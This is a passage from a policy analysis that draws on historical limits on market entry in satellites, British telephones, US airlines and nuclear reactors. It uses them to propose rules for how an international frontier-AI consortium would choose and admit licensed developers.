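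In the same proceeding, companies disagreed over how much money an applicant should have to raise in advance. AT&T and Hughes wanted everyone to meet the same financial test, so that nobody could hoard scarce positions in orbit. The separate international operators objected because lenders were reluctant to finance a system before Intelsat had finished considering it. The FCC sided mainly with AT&T and Hughes but let applicants for less crowded positions ask for more time. Such a test can stop companies from collecting licences they never use, but it can also exclude a capable newcomer that needs a licence to attract investors.

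In international telephony, undersea fibre-optic cables competed with Intelsat more strongly than the private satellite companies did. Fibre gave clearer calls without the half-second delay of a satellite, and Hahn and Kroszner note that the American ban on connecting to the telephone network did not apply to private cables. GAO reports that such cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. The satellite companies did better in television, where the FCC had restricted them less. By 1996, broadcasters within a region could choose from several systems, though Intelsat members owned many of them. Intelsat still dominated transmissions across oceans.

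#### Privatisation

In 1996 American officials thought too few of Intelsat's members would agree to abolish its intergovernmental structure, but three years later Intelsat decided to become a private company. According to *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony from a GAO official, competitors had complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and some of its own investors thought intergovernmental decision-making was too slow for a competitive market. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's American licences depend on how thoroughly it privatised.

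On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company, and its former investors received shares in proportion to their old stakes. They owned the company until January 2005, when four investment firms completed their purchase. Even then, Intelsat could draw on decades of business relationships, and some customers would have had to replace expensive equipment to switch providers. Most of the companies and experts GAO interviewed thought access to foreign markets had improved. They generally credited trade agreements and the privatisation of telephone companies, and many said the ORBIT Act had made little or no difference.

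### British telephones

Britain's Post Office ran almost all of the country's telephones until 1981, when Parliament created a separate state corporation, British Telecom (BT), and allowed the government to license rivals. In February 1982 the government licensed Mercury, a new company backed by Cable and Wireless, Barclays and BP. Mercury planned to connect the main business centres with fibre-optic cables.

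In November 1983 the responsible minister, Kenneth Baker, announced that the government did not intend to license any other national fixed network for seven years. This gave Mercury time to build its network and BT time to adjust. Investors also learned how much competition to expect before the government sold just over half of BT in 1984. Cable television companies had, or would soon have, wires into homes, but they could offer telephone calls only in partnership with BT or Mercury.

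BT's engineers opposed even this one competitor, and their union told its members not to connect Mercury to BT's network. Mercury had to get a court order in late 1983 to stop this. BT and Mercury then could not agree on terms for connecting their networks, so the new regulator, Oftel, set the terms in October 1985. Mercury did not start its full telephone service until 1986, when more than two of its seven protected years had passed.

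The government began its review on time, in November 1990. Its White Paper of March 1991, *Competition and Choice*, ended the duopoly on domestic fixed networks and promised to consider every new application on its merits. Cable companies could now sell telephone services in their own right. In 1993 the government licensed Energis, a subsidiary of the company that ran the national electricity grid. But until 1996, only BT and Mercury were licensed to run their own international links. The government also barred BT from broadcasting television over its main network for years afterwards, to encourage cable companies to invest.

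Seven years of protection did not produce a strong competitor. BT still had roughly 95% of the market when the duopoly ended, and in 1997 Cable and Wireless merged Mercury with three cable companies. Mercury might have done worse without protection, and it did give large businesses an alternative. But the case suggests that a few small licensees may not restrain a much larger consortium.

The fixed period made it hard for the government to avoid a decision, but it did not determine the outcome. Baker had promised to keep the market closed for seven years but had not promised to open it afterwards. A government less keen on competition could have held the same review and extended the duopoly.

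### American airlines

Congress set no such period when it restricted entry to the airline industry. Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, an airline that had flown a route continuously from 14 May of that year until the law took effect in August could claim a permanent right to it. Sixteen of these companies became the trunk airlines, which flew the main routes between large cities. Anyone else had to convince the regulator, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, that "public convenience and necessity" required another airline.

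The Board reportedly admitted no new trunk airline in the next forty years. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy reported that the Board had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. The Board could also refuse an application by delaying. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to offer cheap flights between New York and California. The Board took no action for more than six years, then dismissed the application because its information was out of date.

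The Board did admit smaller airlines to a lower tier. From the mid-1940s it gave local airlines temporary permission to serve small towns, but often required them to make so many stops that they could not compete for long-distance passengers. Congress made their rights permanent in 1955, and the Board later relaxed some of the conditions. By 1978 mergers had reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to ten, but they still carried about nine-tenths of domestic traffic.

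Established airlines could argue at the Board's hearings that a newcomer would harm them. They also fought competition where the Board had no authority. In 1968 Texas gave the company that became Southwest permission to fly within the state. Braniff, Continental and Texas International challenged this in court, and Southwest could not start flying until June 1971. Texas International had itself begun as one of the Board's small local airlines.

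Airlines that flew within a single state helped discredit the system by charging much less than regulated airlines did on routes of similar length. Pacific Southwest's fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was roughly half the regulated fare for that distance. Critics could now cite these fares as evidence of what open entry might do. Alfred Kahn, an economist, became the Board's chairman in 1977 and began approving more routes and discounts. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Most of the trunk airlines and the main pilots' union had opposed deregulation, but United, the largest airline, supported it.

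The Act stopped requiring a new airline to prove that the public needed it, and instead required opponents to prove that its service would be against the public interest. It also scheduled the end of the Board's powers over routes (at the end of 1981) and domestic fares (at the start of 1983), and the Board's abolition at the start of 1985. New airlines still needed a safety certificate from a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, and fatal accident rates continued to fall in the following decade. Congress could therefore remove the limit on the number of competitors without removing the safety standard. That would be harder for AI if the number of developers itself affected the risk, as the arguments about racing suggest.

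### American nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly over nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it. A new Act in 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government owned the fuel until 1964. The law did not limit the number of licences, so this was closer to a general opening than to a first tier. Which companies entered depended mostly on which could afford to build a reactor. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission issued early construction permits to two of the country's largest electricity companies, Commonwealth Edison for a plant near Chicago and Consolidated Edison for one near New York.

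Taxpayers had paid for most of the research behind these reactors, and Congress did not want a few companies to use the results to dominate the electricity industry. The 1954 Act therefore required the commission to get the Attorney General's advice on competition before issuing a commercial licence. The commission could issue commercial licences only after formally finding that a type of reactor had "practical value", and it did not make that finding during the 1950s or 1960s. Instead it licensed power stations as research and development projects, which required no antitrust review, even when electricity companies were ordering large plants for ordinary commercial use.

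Small electricity companies owned by towns or by their customers often could not afford a reactor. Many wanted to buy a share in a large company's plant, or use its power lines to bring in electricity from elsewhere. Several towns went to court to demand antitrust reviews, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1969 that the commission did not have to hold them for research licences. Congress changed the law in December 1970, sixteen years after it first provided for the reviews.

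A company applying to build a reactor now had to supply information about its position in the electricity market. The Attorney General had up to 180 days to advise the commission, which published the advice. If he recommended a hearing, or if an affected competitor successfully asked for one, a licensing board heard evidence. The commission then decided whether the licence "would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". It could refuse the licence, attach conditions or, if the area needed the electricity, approve the plant despite a problem. A second review before the reactor started operating was necessary only if the company's situation had changed significantly.

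The usual remedy was to attach conditions. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in 1975, and one of its appeal boards later required Alabama Power to offer a local cooperative a share in the Farley plant. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1982. The cooperative gained access to nuclear power without building or running a reactor. However, Farley's first unit had started commercial operation in 1977, so Alabama Power had used the plant for several years before the dispute ended.

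The reviews lost much of their purpose as other agencies gained power over the electricity market. During the 1990s Congress and federal energy regulators increasingly required companies to carry their competitors' electricity. The Justice Department could still enforce ordinary antitrust law, and the nuclear regulator had come to see its own reviews as redundant. Companies had also stopped applying to build reactors. In 1999 the regulator decided to stop reviewing competition when an operating licence changed hands, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the reviews for new applications. An AI consortium could not count on other agencies, because no international body enforces antitrust law.

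### Comparing the openings

| Industry | First admitted | Wait for later entrants | Main opposition | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International satellites | PanAmSat, beside Intelsat | About 12 years before the planned end of limits on telephone traffic; over 11 years from Orion's application to its launch | State telephone companies that owned Intelsat; later PanAmSat, on a smaller issue | Rival technology, stepwise relaxation with an end date, then privatisation in 2001 |
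| British telephones | Mercury, beside BT | About nine years from Mercury's licence to the opening of domestic networks, and until 1996 for international links | BT's engineers opposed Mercury; a ministerial promise kept out others | A government review after a fixed seven-year period |
| American airlines | Airlines already flying in 1938, sixteen of which became trunk carriers | 40 years for trunk routes; smaller airlines entered a lower tier from the 1940s | Most trunk airlines, the pilots' union and, in Texas, a former local airline | Cheap flights within states, a reforming regulator and an Act of Congress in 1978 |
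| American reactors | Large electricity companies | No fixed wait, but 16 years before antitrust reviews could help small companies | Large companies that resisted sharing plants or power lines | No formal cap to end; Congress required reviews in 1970 and dropped them for new applications in 2005 |

These histories support the prediction that companies that get into a restricted market will then resist new competitors. PanAmSat and Texas International are especially relevant because both had started as newcomers. PanAmSat used an ordinary regulatory consultation and Texas International went to court, so neither needed a cartel. But companies do not always want a market kept closed. United backed deregulation although most other large airlines opposed it, and PanAmSat supported removing restrictions that limited its own business.

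The histories also suggest that a fixed date helps. The airline law of 1938 had no review date, and the restriction lasted forty years. Britain reviewed its duopoly almost exactly when the promised seven years ended, and the FCC's January 1997 deadline at least gave the satellite companies a date to plan around. This evidence is limited, because the British and American governments of the time already favoured more competition. Even if both markets had opened fully on schedule, the true success rate could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 5%).

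Competitors outside the regulator's reach may have done as much as any date to open these markets. Undersea cables took telephone traffic from Intelsat, and airlines in Texas and California showed passengers that fares could be lower. An AI consortium would be trying to prevent this kind of competition, at least near the frontier. If it succeeded, excluded developers could not point to a working example of their own, and a first tier could stay closed longer than these markets did.

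The four industries are also a selective sample. Economists wrote a lot about American airlines because the market stayed closed for a long time and its opening was dramatic. A market that began with a few firms and opened quietly two years later would attract far less attention. These cases are therefore evidence that long exclusion can happen, but not of how common it is.

These cases are even less useful as a guide to how quickly to admit new AI developers, because a bad applicant could do much less harm. If Orion had failed, its investors would have lost money and some customers would have needed another satellite. If Mercury had failed, most callers would have stayed with BT. Admitting too few firms risked high prices and poor service, so it is easy in hindsight to say that regulators should have moved faster.

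Nuclear reactors are the closest parallel to the danger feared from AI. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, but the regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year, so one company's accident delayed uninvolved companies. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Early AI licensees could have the same legitimate reason to worry about a careless newcomer. However, stolen model weights would not stay in one place as a damaged reactor does.

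## Rules for choosing licensees and admitting later ones

The consortium must be able to refuse a careless developer, but in the airline and satellite industries officials used a similar power to protect companies that were already in the market. Good rules could limit that misuse without taking the power away. Anyone designing such rules can draw on the voting system in MacAskill's draft treaty, but otherwise has to work largely from analogy.

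### Who would decide

In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity. Approving an outside training run is apparently not a major decision, so the US could grant or refuse approval alone with its 52% of the votes. If members reclassified it as a major decision, approval would need two-thirds of the votes. The US could then no longer grant approval alone, but it could still block it, because everyone else together would have only 48%.

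The summary of the plan that Forethought published also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, a condition missing from the treaty text. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the US would need five partners, and any four of the smaller founders could block the decision.

Companies may own shares in the project but may not vote, and MacAskill does not explain what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If those votes disappear, everyone else's share of the vote grows. He is also unclear about whether the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, and about how voting works before outsiders have bought the 23% on sale to them.

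| Whose equity counts | American share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone under the treaty text? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | No |
| All except 23% that companies have bought | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | Yes |

So a rule meant to keep companies from voting could give the US a two-thirds majority by itself. The treaty should require six founders to agree, which would prevent this however members counted the votes.

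MacAskill lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision. If withdrawing a licence counts as enforcement, it would be harder than granting one. With its 52% of the vote, the US could license an American company by simple majority and later stop the other members from punishing that company.

Members would also have a financial reason to find every applicant unready, because the consortium would be licensing its own rivals. In the $100 billion version of the Cournot example, the consortium would earn $25 billion a year as the only seller, but $4 billion if it competed with three equal licensees. The US, as owner of 52%, would bear about $10.9 billion of that $21 billion loss. Real licensees would have weaker models than the consortium and would probably take less of its business, but the incentive to reject them would still be strong.

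The consortium's contractors create the opposite problem, because they are the most likely first applicants and the consortium would depend on them to build its best model. A contractor that wanted a licence could hint that its engineers might lose interest in the project without one. Replacing the contractor would be slow, because choosing one is a major decision. MacAskill would also invite companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy shares, so a single company could be part-owner, contractor and applicant at once.

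Asking countries to abstain when they have an interest would not work well, because the US would hardly accept how much voting power this could give China. If the US abstained whenever an American company had applied for or already held a licence, and China had bought all the equity on sale, China would have 48% of the remaining votes, or 61% if the reserved 10% did not count.

Members would do better to vote on the standard and let a separate licensing board apply it. The board would have its own budget, and each person on it would serve a single fixed term and own no shares in any developer. Members could not dismiss anyone on the board over an unwelcome decision. The US would still influence the board by helping to appoint it, so appointments should need the agreement of six founders.

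### Four ways to choose

Every applicant would first have to meet the minimum standards for security, safety record and governance. If more applicants passed than the board wanted to license, it would need a way to choose among them.

One method is to fix the number of licensees, say at three, and pick the best applicants. This gives applicants a reason to exceed the minimum standard. But if one applicant deserves two points more than another, and the assessors' error on each score has a standard deviation of three points, the worse applicant will score higher 32% of the time. A close ranking therefore depends partly on luck, and a biased assessor could change it without anyone noticing.

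An auction would leave officials less room for favouritism and raise money that the consortium could share with excluded countries. However, it would favour rich companies, and a company that planned to spend little on safety could afford to bid more. Existing licensees could also buy later licences to keep them out of use. In the Cournot example without the consortium's own sales, a fourth seller would earn $4 billion a year, while each of the three incumbents would lose $2.25 billion. No incumbent would outbid the newcomer alone, but together they would lose $6.75 billion, so they could outbid it jointly. The board would have to forbid joint bids and take back any licence that its holder did not use.

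A lottery among qualified applicants is harder to manipulate than a comparison of their merits. The US Federal Communications Commission used lotteries for mobile-telephone licences in the 1980s because comparing applicants at hearings took too long. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many of them from speculators. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it for a reported $41 million. Congress authorised licence auctions in 1993.

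Speculators would be less of a problem in a lottery for AI licences, since few of them could build a site that keeps out foreign intelligence agencies. But a qualified company might enter through several subsidiaries. With three licences and ten other entrants, entering three times instead of once would raise its chance of winning at least one licence from 27% to 58%. Each owner should therefore have only one entry.

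Under an open standard, the board would license every applicant who passed, so applicants wouldn't compete with each other for licenses. But a general opening would work the same way, and only a very demanding standard would keep the first tier small. Nobody would know in advance whether two or twenty developers would pass, and the board could quietly adjust the standard to get the number it wanted.

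A lottery is probably the best choice when several applicants have clearly met the minimum, because their remaining differences are hard to measure. The board could set the number of licences by how many developers its inspectors can follow, publish that number before applications open and give unsuccessful applicants priority in the next round. A lottery could still give every licence to developers from one country, which would be awkward. If three licences were drawn among nine qualified applicants, five of them American, Americans would win all three 12% of the time. A limit of one licence per country would prevent that, but it would disadvantage applicants from countries with several good developers.

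### Secret criteria

Whichever method the board used, applicants would need to know the standard. An American executive order, by contrast, lets officials sort models and companies by criteria that most outsiders cannot see, though it does not decide who may train a model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, tells agencies to create a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part can give the government early access to those models and help it choose "trusted partners", which may use a model before its wider release.

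Some secrecy is justified because classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she also notes that smaller companies and independent researchers cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Reddy (2026) points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether its own model is covered only by joining the scheme.

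The agencies finished the rest of the framework in August and kept it secret too. *The new secret White House AI rulebook* (AI Now Institute) reports that only participating companies can see it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers mostly did not get the preview. The White House does not plan to publish the framework (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) and had not done so by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

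Seeing the rules early gives participants an advantage even if officials treat everyone fairly. A company that has read the rules can design its next model and paperwork to satisfy them, while a company that hasn't must guess. A consortium's contractors would have a similar head start if it let them see the licensing standard a year early.

The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). RUSI thinks trusted status could become commercially valuable and help companies win government contracts. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

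According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), something like licensing is already happening. It cites the June suspension of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model widely after officials agreed in July. The left-leaning think tank also describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while letting through a rival's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. While the criteria are secret, outsiders can't easily prove or disprove such favouritism, and an honest official can't show that a refusal was fair.

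The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends that government-funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. A licensing board could likewise publish its standard and scoring method while keeping the exact tests secret.

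### Funding by the companies under review

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral reports that independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

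Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the industry down if necessary. The Indian Express reports that the body would also set the benchmarks that define a frontier model. It would therefore both write and apply the rules, much as the NSA does.

By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The body's planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. This is reasonable, since governments often struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere,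 accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and says the real dispute is over who writes the rules. Both he and those developers have a commercial interest in how that dispute is settled.

Relying on licensees to fund the board would be especially risky in a first tier because there would be so few of them. If three companies each paid a third of the board's budget, withdrawing one licence would cost the board a third of its income, compared with a ninth if nine companies shared the budget equally. But a board that charged each licensee a fee would also gain money by admitting newcomers, which would partly offset the pressure to keep them out. The consortium could reduce the board's loss from withdrawing a licence by collecting the fee for the whole term in advance and keeping it if the company broke the rules.

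Applicants' costs matter too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to reach the frontier. She argues that the effect depends on where regulators set the threshold and who pays. The board could pay for the first assessment out of existing licensees' fees and take a deposit from the applicant, which it would refund unless the application was frivolous. Existing licensees would surely object to helping pay for the assessment of future competitors.

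### Protections for later applicants

Once the first licences were in use, the board would need rules to stop their holders from keeping everyone else out.

A licence that expires gives the board a regular chance to replace a poor licensee, but only if renewal isn't automatic. If the board renewed each licence with 95% probability, there would be a 74% chance (0.95^6) that all three original licensees remained after two renewals each. Incumbents should therefore have to meet the entry standard in force when they apply for renewal, even if it is stricter than the one they first passed. If each licence lasted three years and one of the three expired every year, outsiders could compete for a place every year.

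Short terms might make licensees hesitate to criticise the consortium when their licences are about to expire, and such criticism is one of the benefits of having licensees. Longer terms would protect their independence but make outsiders wait longer for a licence. Three years seems a reasonable compromise if the licensing board is separate from the managers a licensee might want to criticise.

Dated reviews stop a temporary arrangement from continuing merely because nobody acts to end it, as the seven-year British telephone review did. The companies that signed the White House Accord set some such dates on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates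 will make a missed step easy to notice, but the companies choose their own auditors and their own directors review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

A review by the consortium should therefore have an independent reviewer and a specific question, such as how many more developers the inspectors could supervise. Asking whether the first tier is working well would be less useful, because the licensees could always say yes.

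The simplest protection is to ban licensees from admission panels. The ban should also cover the consortium's contractors and anyone who owns shares in a licensee or has worked for one in the past two years. This would exclude some knowledgeable people, but panels could still call them as witnesses.

Licensees can influence the panel even without a seat on it. Khan warns that when a regulator can keep revising its rules, the companies with the most technical expertise can keep influencing those rules. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. If the licensing board did the same, licensees could still recommend a stricter standard, but a rejected applicant could answer their evidence in public.

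Disclosure of lobbying would help outsiders find out who had asked for a rule. A register of meetings with the board would miss a lot, though, because licensees would also lobby their home governments, which help to appoint the board and vote on the standard. Each member government would therefore have to publish its meetings with licensees about admission. Even a complete register would not stop anyone from lobbying, and it would have an effect only if people read it.

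Profit sharing is more promising as a way to discourage racing than as a way to keep the market open. Licensees that earned less from a closed market would have less reason to defend it, but they could still lose a lot by opening it. In the Cournot example, three newcomers cost each of three incumbents $4.2 billion a year. If the consortium took half of all profits, each incumbent would still lose $2.1 billion, far more than a lobbying campaign would cost. The newcomers could not compensate the incumbents either, because they would earn about $6.1 billion together while the incumbents would lose $12.6 billion. Pooling all profits among the licensees would be worse, because each would then gain from high prices across the whole market.

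### A refused application

The board could also have a duty to admit every qualified applicant unless it published reasons for refusing. A shortage of inspectors could be one reason if there were fewer places than qualified applicants. The duty would matter most when an applicant had a real fault but the incumbents would have opposed its admission even without that fault.

Suppose a South Korean company applies on 1 March 2036 and the board has 180 days to decide. Testers hired by the board break into the company's site and copy a decoy file the size of a model's weights through a connection that technicians use to maintain the cooling system. The company does not notice for four days. The board refuses the licence on 20 August, eight days before the deadline.

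The published decision identifies the part of the security standard that the company failed and the kind of test it failed. It states that the board will withdraw its objection if the company passes a repeat test. It doesn't describe the route the testers took, since that would help thieves. Only the company and a three-person appeal panel receive the full report, which they would have to guard carefully. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the sensitive details collected under the American order could attract attackers. A file listing developers' weaknesses could attract them too.

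The company appeals, admitting the fault but arguing that an existing licensee has the same kind of connection and has never faced this test. The panel orders the board to test all three licensees within 60 days. Two pass and one fails. The refusal stands, because the fault is unsafe even if a competitor has it too, but the licensee that failed must stop training until it has fixed the problem. The South Korean company replaces its connection, passes the repeat test in December and receives a licence in January 2037, more than ten months after applying.

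If the board had not been required to give reasons, it might have said only that the company was "not yet ready". The company would not have known what to fix, and nobody would have discovered the incumbent's fault.

If the board refused a company in order to protect the incumbents' profits, it would need a pretext that could survive an appeal. It could give newcomers harder tests, so the panel should be able to order the same test for incumbents. It could also raise the standard just before the company applied, so new requirements should normally apply only after a notice period. If a sudden discovery made delay dangerous, the board could skip the notice period but would have to apply the new requirement to incumbents immediately as well.

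A shortage of inspectors would be the easiest reason for refusing a licence to abuse, because members could cause a shortage by cutting the board's budget. The board should therefore have to publish how many developers its staff can supervise. If it refuses an applicant for lack of inspectors, members should have to pay for another inspection team within a year.

The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restrictions the US government places on AI models. No existing international court would automatically hear a company's complaint against the consortium, so the treaty would have to create the appeal panel and give it power over the board. A powerful home state could still ignore the panel's ruling.

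### Discretion or automatic opening

If a licensing board is free to refuse applicants, licensees and governments can capture it. But if the law admits applicants automatically on a fixed date, it may admit them before anyone can supervise them safely. Requiring the board to give reasons, allow appeals and apply the same tests to every applicant would limit its discretion, but someone would still have to judge whether a developer is safe enough.

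In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on the related question of whether the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model. As Khan describes it, OpenAI's plan would require a government centre to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. Khan observes that OpenAI's version would have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to finish on time. Under Anthropic's version, an overstretched or biased agency could do more harm to a safe developer.

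A licence covers training as well as release, so a mistaken admission could be more serious than if it covered release alone. Suppose one applicant in ten is unsafe, and the board misses its deadline for one application in five, whether or not the applicant is safe. If a missed deadline meant automatic admission, 2% of applications would admit an unsafe developer that the board had not finished examining. With nine applicants, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 17%. If a missed deadline meant refusal, 18% of applications would leave a safe developer waiting, or between one and two of the nine on average.

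On these assumptions, refusal is the better default if admitting one unsafe developer does more than nine times as much harm as delaying one safe developer. In the six-licensee version of the Cournot example, a newcomer that waited six months would lose about $1 billion in profit. If that were the only cost of delay, the threshold would be about $9 billion, and a serious theft or loss of control could easily cost more. Unsafe applicants might also withhold documents to cause delays, which would make automatic admission riskier. But automatic refusal would let a captured board exclude newcomers by doing nothing, as the American airline regulator did when it ignored World Airways for six years.

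A deadline that neither approves nor rejects a late application automatically avoids some of both problems. The board would have to say yes or no by the deadline and publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, the application would pass to the appeal panel, which could appoint its own assessors. Meanwhile, no existing licensee could renew its licence or receive a higher training limit, so incumbents would lose something from delay. They might then press for a quick refusal, but the applicant could at least appeal it.

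Setting deadlines for admission decisions without fixing their outcomes also suits MacAskill's aim to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Someone setting a date in 2030 for automatic admission could not know how dangerous a near-frontier model would be in 2036. But a captured board could meet every deadline and still refuse every applicant. If it rejected everyone in two consecutive rounds, an outside panel should have to re-examine both the standard and the refusals.

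A small automatic right might be acceptable. For example, an applicant whose decision was overdue could start with runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the normal limit, if it had already passed the security tests and accepted inspectors. It would gain experience while it waited. The risk would be smaller but not negligible, because if efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in about two years would match today's 10^27 model.

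The general opening is harder to handle this way, because it would end the cap for everyone at once. Suppose the treaty set a date and allowed members to postpone it. If postponement needed only a simple majority, the US could postpone the opening forever. If it needed two-thirds of the votes and six founders, any four of the smaller founders could block postponement and force the opening, even when the inspectors thought it dangerous.

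A safer rule would let the licensing board postpone the opening by one year at a time, based on published evidence that the appeal panel had examined. Each postponement would need evidence from the previous twelve months, so the board could not keep relying on an old accident or an outdated test. Members might still dislike the result, but the US could not keep the market closed by itself, nor could four countries with eager developers open it on their own.
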